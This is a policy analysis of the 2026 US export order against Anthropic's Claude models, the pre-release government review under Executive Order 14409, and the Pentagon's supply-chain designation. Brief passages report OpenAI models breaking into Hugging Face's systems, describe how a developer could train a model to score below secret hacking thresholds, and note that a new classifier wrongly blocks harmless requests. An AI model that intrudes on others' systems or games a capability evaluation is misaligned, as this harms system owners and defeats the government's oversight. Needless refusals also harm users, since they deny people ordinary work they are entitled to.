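Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the order before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Kessler said the decision rested on the government's own risk evaluation, and that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, makes such assessments. But according to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested its safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily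 strong. This doesn't prove that the order was unjustified, since very strong safeguards can still have a gap, but it makes it harder to see what CAISI could have found on June 12 that called for a worldwide ban.

The way the dispute ended also suggests that foreign access was not the main problem. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which it says blocks the reported method in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised to work more closely with the government. Lutnick then withdrew the controls for every country. His statement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. Export controls normally keep an item from certain buyers, but this one kept the models from everyone until Anthropic changed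 the product and accepted new duties.

### The two powers Lutnick cited

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power.

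The second is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a license for particular transactions because of an unacceptable risk that the item will go to a military intelligence agency in a country of concern. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this fear some factual basis. But the provision is tied to specific countries, such as China and Russia, whereas Lutnick's order covered every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using the provision that broadly.

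Both powers also require an item that the export rules cover. The rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the blueprints for an engine part. Lutnick didn't say which item the Claude models were required to develop, produce or use. The definition lists "models" among the forms technology can take, but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, long before models like Claude existed. The AI Diffusion Rule had covered a model's weights, which are files that someone can copy and send abroad. Mayer Brown believes the June letter may be the first time Commerce has treated an AI model itself as controlled technology.

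#### Remote use as an export

Even if a model is a controlled item, a foreigner who uses it over the internet receives only its answers, while the weights stay in the data center. BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009 and 2014 that its rules did not cover remote use of chips or software. It said in a third opinion, in 2011, that a cloud company did not make a deemed export when a foreign administrator handled a customer's technology on its systems. Cloud companies had relied on these opinions for years, and all three were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent his letter.

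The policy analyst Alasdair Phillips-Robins argues in *Why Commerce’s Anthropic export letter may be legally flawed* (2026) that there was no export to restrict. His argument is strongest for ordinary customers and weaker for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because some of them presumably work with the models' source code or technical details. Disclosing these to them could be a deemed export.

Lutnick's license requirement was too broad to fit a narrower reading of the letter, in which BIS was concerned with what the models can produce and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. An attack program that Claude writes for a user in another country crosses a border, so it looks more like an export than the user's access does. But a requirement based on that idea would need to cover only dangerous output, and Lutnick's covered every use, including help with a school essay.

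The Remote Access Security Act, a bill pending in Congress when Lutnick sent the letter, would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this power now. The bill supports this reading but doesn't prove it, because legislators sometimes write bills to settle doubt about a power an agency may already have.

BIS's November 2026 restrictions on rented compute are better evidence, because they regulated the chips' suppliers and did not declare remote use an export. If BIS had been confident in the theory behind the June letter, it could have used that theory to write a simpler rule.

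### Review by other departments and by a court

Kessler told the House committee that the June letter did not go through the interagency review that license applications receive. He said this review was not required because is-informed letters follow a different procedure. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) describes the use of such a letter as normal but the breadth of this one as unprecedented.

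Kessler's answer may be correct for the military intelligence regulation but still not settle the question for the power over emerging technologies. The four House members wrote that the law on emerging technologies requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies a technology for control. They asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, what allowed it to skip it. This power could more easily support a worldwide rule than the military intelligence power, which is quicker to use but concerns particular countries.

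Mayer Brown points to a more regular method. The export rules have a temporary category for items that don't yet have their own classification, and BIS could use it to publish technical criteria for the models that concern it. Developers could then tell before a launch whether they needed a license.

Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and negotiated. The Next Web (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued the government in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to vacate the order. Legion is an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the company's court complaint, which said that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the model was "integral" to its product. Legion also argued that the order went beyond what the export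 statute allows. That was probably its best argument, because the statute exempts most BIS decisions from the usual judicial review, but courts can still sometimes stop an agency from acting outside its powers.

Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving no order for the judge to vacate. Legion could argue that the case still matters because Lutnick kept the option of bringing the controls back, but a court may prefer to wait until he does. No ruling on the letter's legality has become public, so the next developer to receive such a letter will have no court decision to rely on.

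### Days, revenue and customers

The length of the interruption depended on the model and the customer. Spencer Fane counts 18 days to the withdrawal of the controls. The durations in the table run to the day when users could return.

| Model and users | Lost access | Regained access | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 on Anthropic's own services | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft | June 12 | Soon after July 1 | At least 19 |
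| Mythos 5, approved American organizations | June 12 | Between June 26 and 30 | 14 to 18 |
| Mythos 5, other partners | June 12 | July 1 or later | At least 19 |

Fable 5 had been available for three days before the order. Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.1, by around September 1, about 84 days after Fable 5's release. The order kept Fable 5 off the market for nearly a quarter of its time as the newest Fable model. For comparison, Chinese open-weight models trail American ones by two to eight months, depending on the test.

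The order may also have slowed work on later models. AI developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments, and Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the company's best model for two weeks. Nobody has published an estimate of any slowdown. The quick arrival of Fable 5.1 suggests that it was small, although nobody knows when Anthropic would have released that model without the order.

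Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it returned. The new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding, and the requests it blocks go to an older model, Opus 4.8. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5's performance had declined, according to *Fable's return and fallout*. Such complaints are common after a popular model changes, but Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier raises false alarms.

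#### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had to tell investors about the order. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026), a Reuters report on the prospectus, describes a warning that the government could take similar action again and that this could do "significant reputational harm". The report gives no figure for sales or customers lost in June. The warning it quotes about "material revenue losses" refers to events in February, when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

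Anthropic's third-quarter results could easily mislead someone looking for the order's cost, because the shutdown fell almost entirely in the second quarter, which was profitable. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose more slowly in the third quarter, to $17 billion, and that the company made an operating loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts the loss at $567 million, after a profit of $974 million the quarter before, and attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing costs.

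Customers who left in June could still have reduced revenue in later months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, offers other reasons for the slower growth, including stronger competition from OpenAI, the poor reception of several Claude models and customers' dislike of Anthropic's rule that it keep Fable users' data for 30 days. Anthropic had introduced that rule before the government intervened, to help detect misuse. Revenue also grew by about 45 percent in three months, so any losses from departures were small compared with the gains from new customers or from existing customers spending more.

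A rough calculation puts the direct loss at about $120 million, or 1 percent of second-quarter revenue. Growth of 45 percent to about $17 billion implies revenue of around $11.7 billion in the second quarter, or $130 million a day, so Anthropic would normally have taken in about $2.4 billion over the 19 days. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that and that half of those customers used another Claude model instead. Both assumptions could be well off, but a loss several times larger is unlikely because subscribers kept paying during the shutdown and all the older models stayed available.

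Investors had more reason to worry about what might happen next than about the direct loss. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated what Anthropic would be worth 90 days after its share sale. Its pessimistic estimate rose from about $627 billion during the ban to about $720 billion after the repeal, while its middle estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion. These are one forecaster's figures, but they fit the size of the direct loss. The order had little effect on Anthropic's probable value but made the bad outcomes worse, and the repeal undid only half to three-quarters of that damage.

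### Zhipu's shares and GLM-5.2

The most visible beneficiary was Zhipu, a developer already on the Entity List. Quartz reports that its Hong Kong shares rose by as much as 48 percent on Monday, June 15, the first trading day after the order, before losing part of the gain. The company was worth HK$489 billion (about $63 billion) that day.

Zhipu announced its new model, GLM-5.2, around the time of the order. The company promised unrestricted access to the model and said that advanced AI should not "be withdrawn at any time". Graylin and Rosenwasser date the release to the day after the order, but Quartz wrote on June 15 that it was still to come that week, and Zhipu's release notes give the date as June 16.

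There is no sign that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 early because of the order. The model came out 70 days after GLM-5.1, almost exactly Zhipu's average interval between releases since its listing. The order did give Zhipu a good advertising slogan and two weeks without competition from Anthropic's best model.

Zhipu's share price is also weaker evidence than it looks, because on the same Monday JPMorgan raised its target for the shares from HK$950 to HK$1,400 and Bank of America began recommending them. If investors expected foreign customers to leave American models, MiniMax should have gained too. Its shares rose only 7.4 percent despite a Bank of America recommendation, although JPMorgan had become less favorable toward it. Much of Zhipu's larger jump therefore probably came from news specific to Zhipu.

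Investors did not seem to think the advantage would disappear when Fable 5 returned. Zhipu was worth about $65 billion at one point in July, slightly more than on the day of the jump. But its shares had already risen more than tenfold since January, and Bank of America thought Chinese developers were winning customers mainly because American models were becoming more expensive. Neither the share price nor the bank's comments show how many customers switched because of the order.

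Quartz also quotes Peter Alexander, a consultant at Z-Ben Advisors, who warned that the order could drive AI engineers to Chinese companies. He estimated that about 40 percent of AI engineers in the United States are of Chinese origin. Many of them must be American citizens or green-card holders, so the order directly affected a smaller group. It also applied to only one employer, whose staff could use Mythos 5 again after two weeks.

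*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and called for the European Union to develop its own AI. European customers did not cause the dispute and could not end it, which is a stronger reason to keep a second supplier than the loss of one model for 19 days. However, Europe's developers would need years and a great deal of computing power to provide an equally good model.

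### Whether the constraint lasts

As conditions for Lutnick's withdrawal of the restrictions, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for its present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick said he could restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to models that are a significant advance in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

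The government kept some control over access even when no license was required. On June 30 Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government to give more Glasswing partners, in the United States and abroad, access to Mythos 5. A company that has just lost its best models for 19 days is likely to ask before expanding access, even if the law doesn't require it.

Other developers have drawn similar lessons. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a public order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. The June letter thus puts pressure on companies to follow that process, even though it is formally optional and the letter might not survive in court.

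Another worldwide shutdown is less likely because the first angered American customers and members of both parties, and because most developers will probably cooperate earlier to avoid one. The letter Anthropic received is the only such letter about an AI model to become public, although a developer that received a narrower one might not disclose it.

The lasting effect on release dates will therefore probably come from developers cooperating with the government before release. Under the June executive order, they can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. This may not delay the release if they are still finishing their own testing, but if they hold a finished model for the full 30 days, each release will lose more time than Fable 5 lost in June.

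## Government review before release and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to switch off its best models. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows developers to let the government examine models with advanced hacking abilities early. It does not require a license or penalize refusal.

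### What the executive order sets up

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities. A developer can ask for this decision while its model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

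News reports often describe the 30 days as a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that they come before the release to trusted partners, and that nothing in the order limits how long those partners can have the model to themselves. The whole wait can therefore be written as

wait = NSA decision + government access (up to 30 days) + trusted-partner period

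Only the government's access period has a limit.

The 30-day limit was a compromise. A draft from May allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new drugs. Both the draft and the signed order ruled out mandatory licensing.

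Officials had 60 days to write the detailed framework, and on August 3 a White House official told reporters it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Officials briefed selected companies that week. Companies still had questions about how long a review would take and who would see their models, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

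A coalition of groups from the left and right then called for publication. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the administration declined in November to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite their September agreement, which followed a public-records lawsuit.

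Keeping the hacking tests secret makes sense, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the timetable or the list of officials in charge. If those are secret too, a small developer can't plan a launch around a review, while a large one can ask its contacts in Washington.

### The limited launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a government review before the framework existed. On June 25, two White House offices asked the company to restrict the launch to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Tom's Guide's *The Trump administration just quietly changed how OpenAI will launch* reports that officials would approve access customer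 by customer.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the GPT‑5.6 preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited access at the government's request but did not want this to become the "long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. In OpenAI's tests, the strongest version, Sol, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack on its own. It scored about the same as Anthropic's Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark.

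CAISI then examined the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On the evening of July 7, OpenAI announced that it would release GPT-5.6 to the public on July 9, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

The public therefore waited 13 days. This delay is easier to measure than most because OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman wrote on June 26 that the company had planned an open launch for that day. The 13 days exclude any time the government took before June 26, by which point OpenAI had already shown officials its plans and the models' abilities.

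### How an export order gives the request force

Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's shutdown. But when OpenAI agreed, Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks and had no return date. SmarterX relays press reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had personally called Altman to warn against a public release without government approval.

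A developer that cooperates gives up some days of sales. One that refuses risks an order like Anthropic's, which the Commerce Department can send without warning. Suppose cooperating costs *d* days, a shutdown would last *s* days, and the chance of a shutdown after a refusal is *p*. Counting only days, cooperation is the better choice when

p × s > d

GPT-5.6 lost 13 days and Fable 5 lost 19, so waiting would lose fewer days on average only if *p*, the chance of a shutdown, was above 68 percent. But on June 26 OpenAI could not know that Anthropic's shutdown would end after 19 days. If it feared a 60-day shutdown, a 22 percent chance was enough to justify waiting. A day of shutdown also harms a developer more than a day of waiting, because customers have already built products on the model. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic had threatened criminal penalties as well.

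A developer could challenge such an order in court, and the legal basis of the June letter was doubtful. However, a lawsuit can easily take longer than the two or three months that a model remains its developer's newest product. OpenAI said it agreed because it thought the preview was the best way to reach general release within weeks.

### Delays to later models

Later in the summer, OpenAI voluntarily slowed the release of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that the company was being especially cautious after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July. The US government was among Astra's first testers. On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown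 flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Business users in the Daybreak program received Astra two days later, and OpenAI planned a version with extra safeguards for paying ChatGPT subscribers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). Altman said the release had taken longer than hoped. Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all because of safety concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

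| Model | First outside users | Wider release | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | June 26, about 20 companies | July 9 | 13 days, at the government's request |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, business users in Daybreak | Planned for paying ChatGPT subscribers | Some weeks, from OpenAI's own pause; any government share unknown |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None | None | OpenAI withheld it |
| Gemini 4 | By late October | By late October | Unknown |
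| GPT-6.2 Astra | By November | By November | Unknown |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | November 9 | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | November 9, by application | None | Unknown; Anthropic restricts access itself |

Anthropic promised officials early access in June, so they probably tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. The promise doesn't specify how long the tests would last, and the length of any delay is unknown. If Anthropic's own testing took as long, the review caused no delay.

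GPT-5.6 is the only one of these models with a known delay from a government request. OpenAI's own safety decisions had larger effects on the Astra models. The prospect of government review may have influenced those decisions, since it gives a developer a reason to strengthen its safeguards first. Outsiders can't separate that motive from the company's own worries about a model that can break into well-protected systems.

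Even a full 30-day wait for every model would not reduce the number of releases per year if developers kept working on the next model during the wait. Users would get each model a month late. At the recent rate of improvement on Epoch AI's general index, 14 points a year, the best public model at any given time would score about one point lower than it would without the wait.

RANE, a risk-analysis company, warned after the GPT-5.6 preview that such limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. A thirteen-day delay is short compared with a Chinese lag of two to eight months, so delays would have to become several times longer before American developers lost their lead. Losing foreign customers' trust is a more immediate concern. An administration program offers allies packages of American AI with faster export licenses. Dean Ball, a former administration adviser, told Axios'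 *AI+ Government* (2026) that the abrupt removal of Anthropic's models from foreign use showed that officials no longer considered the program's strategy relevant.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Under an ordinary licensing system, a company must ask permission before it acts, an official can refuse, and acting without permission brings a penalty. The executive order includes none of these requirements or powers, but critics argue that the order and the threat of export controls together have the same effect as a licensing system.

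The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made this argument on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. It added that nobody, apparently not even the administration, knew the requirements for approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, Lee (2026) took the request to OpenAI as evidence that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that a president may need a temporary power to restrict a model. It objects that Congress never granted this power and no published rules limit it. An administration could, for example, name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. The center wants Congress to require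 disclosure and court review of any restriction. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the Lawfare essay on the framework's open questions, so the two don't count as independent support for the licensing argument.

The White House denies that companies need its permission to release models. Just before the wider launch of GPT-5.6, an official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". When Trump signed the executive order, the White House had also denied on social media that it was overseeing AI models, according to *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026).

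The official was right about the executive order, because OpenAI would not have violated it by opening GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. But the official did not mention the export order that the Commerce Department had used two weeks earlier. The White House's position would be more convincing if a developer had released a powerful model over officials' objections and suffered no consequences. The Astra pause gives that position some support, since OpenAI made the decision itself and officials reportedly asked for no changes.

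In one respect, developers are worse off than under real licensing, because they can't rely on informal approval as they could on a license. Anthropic reportedly had the government's approval for Fable 5 but received the export order three days after the release. Anthropic now wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. Just Security suggests that large companies may prefer the informal system because they help write its rules and have better access to the officials who apply them.

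### The dispute over military use

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk came from a separate dispute. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the designation. OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems the next day, according to the Center for American Progress.

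The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, which led to cases in two courts. The first law lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the designation under that law in March, and in August a federal court there found that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The second law is the 2018 supply-chain legislation that the government later used against DeepSeek. Companies challenge designations under it directly in the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld Anthropic's by two votes to one on September 25.

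The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) that Anthropic filed its request for a rehearing on October 13. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic's victory in California did not free it from the designation under the 2018 law because the two court decisions concern separate designations.

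The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Every developer has some influence over its models because it trains them and can change later versions, so the argument could also apply to OpenAI or Google. The Pentagon can answer that Anthropic differed because it had openly objected to certain military uses, but that answer also supports Anthropic's claim of retaliation, because it makes the company's stated position part of the reason for the designation.

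### Who had to stop using Claude

Hegseth at first announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designation was much narrower. Contractors had to keep Claude out of their defense work but could use it for other customers, and businesses without defense contracts could keep using it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft said in March that they would continue to offer Claude outside defense work.

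Some customers reacted more strongly than the law required. In a court filing that month, Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, estimated that the government's actions could cut the company's 2026 revenue by multiple billions of dollars, allowing for customers who read the restrictions broadly. Anthropic had a reason to stress the harm because it was asking a judge to block the designation. It has not published how much revenue it actually lost.

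A loss of $2 billion would equal about 7 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the second and third quarters of 2026. The same amount would buy about 57,000 chips at $35,000 each, so losing customers can eventually reduce how much compute Anthropic can buy. But Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, which suggests that it could still pay for capacity despite the designation.

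Its release dates show no obvious delay either. Fable 5.1 followed Fable 5 after about 84 days, and Fable 5.2 came about 69 days after that. As with Zhipu, these dates can't rule out a small delay or a project the company dropped for lack of money.

### How the designation differs from an Entity List entry

An Entity List entry restricts a developer's suppliers, while a supply-chain risk designation restricts some of its customers.

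| | Entity List entry | Supply-chain risk designation |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to change their behavior | Suppliers of items under US export rules, worldwide | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| What the developer may lose | Chips, equipment and software | Defense sales |
| What it may still do | Sell to American customers | Buy chips and rent compute |
| How the effect can spread | Suppliers avoid similar companies | Contractors drop the product from civilian work too |
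| Likely effect on new models | Slower or smaller training runs | Less money for later training runs |

A designation matters most to a developer that depends on government contracts. Anthropic had many other customers and kept its suppliers, so it could continue to train and release models during the dispute. A start-up that sold mainly to the military might not survive the same designation, even with all the chips it needed.

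Hegseth's first announcement would have removed much of this difference. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing power. If the law had barred them from doing any business with the company, the designation would have cut off Anthropic's compute as well as its defense customers.
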